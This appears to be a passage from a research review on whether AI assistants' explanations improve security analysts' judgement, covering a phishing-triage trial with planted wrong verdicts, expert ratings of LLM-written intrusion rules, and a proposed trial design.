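Evidence from daily work is weaker. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, before and after adoption. There was no clear difference in the first two months, but from the third month adopters closed incidents about 30% faster than the comparison group (p = 0.049). Bono, Grana and Xu point out that organisations that buy an assistant may also be hiring staff or buying other tools. The analysis also left out incidents that took over 12 hours, and it measured the time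 until an analyst marked the incident as resolved. Analysts can mark an incident as resolved after removing an attacker or after dismissing the alert as false, so faster closing doesn't necessarily mean faster repair.

Time spent with a tool may affect trust more than any single explanation. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent over a year developing an assistant inside a security centre. The more the analysts shaped its behaviour, the more comfortable they became trusting its output. Shaping the tool may have built that trust, or analysts who already trusted it may have been more willing to shape it.

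### Wrong verdicts with plausible reasons

One Microsoft trial did include planted mistakes. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent. Another saw its verdicts and could open a file with its reasons. A "blind" group got the emails in the agent's order, with the suspected attacks first, but didn't know an agent was involved.

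The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. For an attack that imitated a Microsoft message, for instance, he reversed the verdict and attached the agent's justification for a genuine Microsoft message, after checking that it did not obviously contradict the email. Each analyst's queue contained one attack wrongly marked as harmless and one harmless email wrongly marked as an attack.

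| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and agreed | Analysts without the agent who reached the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

The differences for "malicious" verdicts may be due to chance. For "not malicious" verdicts, seeing the agent's output made analysts more likely to agree with the verdict, whether it was right or wrong, so they missed far more of the attacks the agent had mislabelled. This is the opposite of what premise 3 requires.

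Analysts may have been reasonable to follow the agent, since the researchers had told them, correctly, that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. Among the last 20 emails in the queue, 19 were harmless and one was a mislabelled attack. Seeing the verdicts led each analyst, on average, to raise about 4 fewer false alarms (0.21 × 19) and miss 0.29 more attacks, or about 14 fewer false alarms for each extra missed attack. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a successful attack costs, and for many organisations it must cost far more than 14 needless checks.

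Bono concludes instead that analysts should not see the emails the agent classifies as harmless, since analysts mostly agree with the agent. The product already works this way, which saves a great deal of time but means that nobody reviews the attacks the agent misses.

The blind group's results show that 78% to 87% of the gain in attacks found per minute came from narrowing the queue to the emails the agent suspected. The verdicts and reasons together accounted for the remaining 13% to 22%. It is unknown how much of that came from the reasons, because no group saw verdicts without reasons.

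### Experts judge a proposed correction

Writing a rule for an intrusion detector is a corrective task. The rule describes the network traffic that should raise an alarm, so a bad one misses the attack or floods analysts with false alerts. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked ten people with relevant expertise to judge rules written by DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open language model well behind today's best. Five were security researchers and three were professors or doctoral students, so few were working operators.

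The detector accepted about 85% of the model's rules, often after automatic correction, but the experts gave positive ratings to only 37.5% of the rules they saw. An automatic syntax check would miss some of the errors. One rule monitored port 22, although the program it was meant to protect used port 2222. Another detected file-sharing traffic but carried a message about password guessing on SSH.

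The researchers removed rules with obvious inventions or bad explanations before showing the rest to the experts. Even so, the experts gave the explanations an average of about 3 out of 5 for helping them understand the rules. Trust in letting the system deploy rules by itself averaged 2 out of 5, and the four most experienced participants judged the rules more harshly than the others did.

Correcting a rejected rule took considerable effort, which the experts rated 4.25 out of 5 on average. One said an engineer would have to research the vulnerability from the beginning before fixing the rule. In that case the proposal saves almost no time, however clearly the model explains it. For such a rule, the most useful explanation might be a recording of the attack and a recording of normal traffic, with the rule's result on each. One participant asked for a similar test of the rules against recorded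 attacks. Such a test would let engineers check the fix itself, which is consistent with the verifiability argument about answers in general.

The study can't show whether the explanations helped the experts recognise bad rules, because Di Filippo and colleagues didn't compare judgements made with and without the explanations. The experts' opinions were also the only measure of whether a rule was good.

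### A trial of the explanation alone

An assistant gathers data, puts cases in order, gives a verdict, proposes a fix and explains it. Comparing work with and without the assistant measures the combined effect of these functions. If administrators are 48% more accurate with the assistant, the explanations may have helped them, or the suggestions may have been better than their own ideas. The explanations may even have done harm that the benefit of the suggestions outweighed.

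To isolate the effect of the explanation, a trial would have to give every operator the same diagnoses and proposed fixes and vary only the accompanying text. One group would see the diagnosis and fix alone, and another would also see the model's explanation. A third could see a text of equal length that restates the alert without giving reasons. If the second and third groups did equally well, any improvement over the first group would not be due to the explanation's content.

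The proposals would have to include more than one kind of mistake. Some should combine a right diagnosis with a wrong fix, as in the case of the Docker Hub image. Others should be wrong about both, and a few should recommend a restart that hides the fault for an hour. Correct diagnoses with faulty explanations are also worth including, because models in the cloud study named the right component by an impossible path. Researchers should take these mistakes from the model's real output where they can, because an error they write themselves may be easier or harder to notice than a real one.

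Operators would work on a copy of a real system with injected faults, as in the ARGUS test, but they would carry out the repair themselves. The researchers could measure time to mitigation, check whether the repair removed the cause, count the wrong fixes that operators accepted, and leave the system running to see whether the fault returned. They could separate the first two steps by asking operators, before they choose a fix, whether they believe the diagnosis. The question may itself make operators more careful, so only a randomly chosen half should get it.

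If explanations work as premises 3 and 4 describe, operators who see them should carry out fewer wrong fixes without rejecting more right ones, so their repairs should improve. If explanations merely persuade, operators will carry out more fixes, both right and wrong. If repairs improve but operators accept wrong fixes as readily as before, that would suggest the explanations supplied useful facts about the fault without improving operators' judgement of the model.

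Such a trial would be large but not impossibly so. Suppose that operators accept 46% of wrong fixes without an explanation, the rate at which analysts accepted wrong "not malicious" verdicts in the phishing trial, and that a good explanation lowers this to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.46 × 0.54 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.46 − 0.30)² ≈ 140

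decisions about wrong fixes. If each operator repairs ten faults and two of them come with a wrong fix, that means 70 operators per group, and somewhat more because two decisions by the same person aren't independent. Microsoft recruited 167 analysts for the phishing trial, but repairing ten faults takes much longer than judging 25 emails.

A company with a system like Diviner could run a cheaper trial during daily operation by hiding the explanation for a random half of incidents. Engineers would still see the diagnosis and any proposed fix, and could choose to open the explanation. The analysis would have to keep each incident in its assigned group even if an engineer opened the explanation, since the incidents where engineers do so may be the hardest. Diviner runs several thousand investigations a month and misses the exact cause in more than half of those scored, so the trial would include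 enough wrong diagnoses without planted errors. The most severe incidents should probably be excluded until the first results are available.
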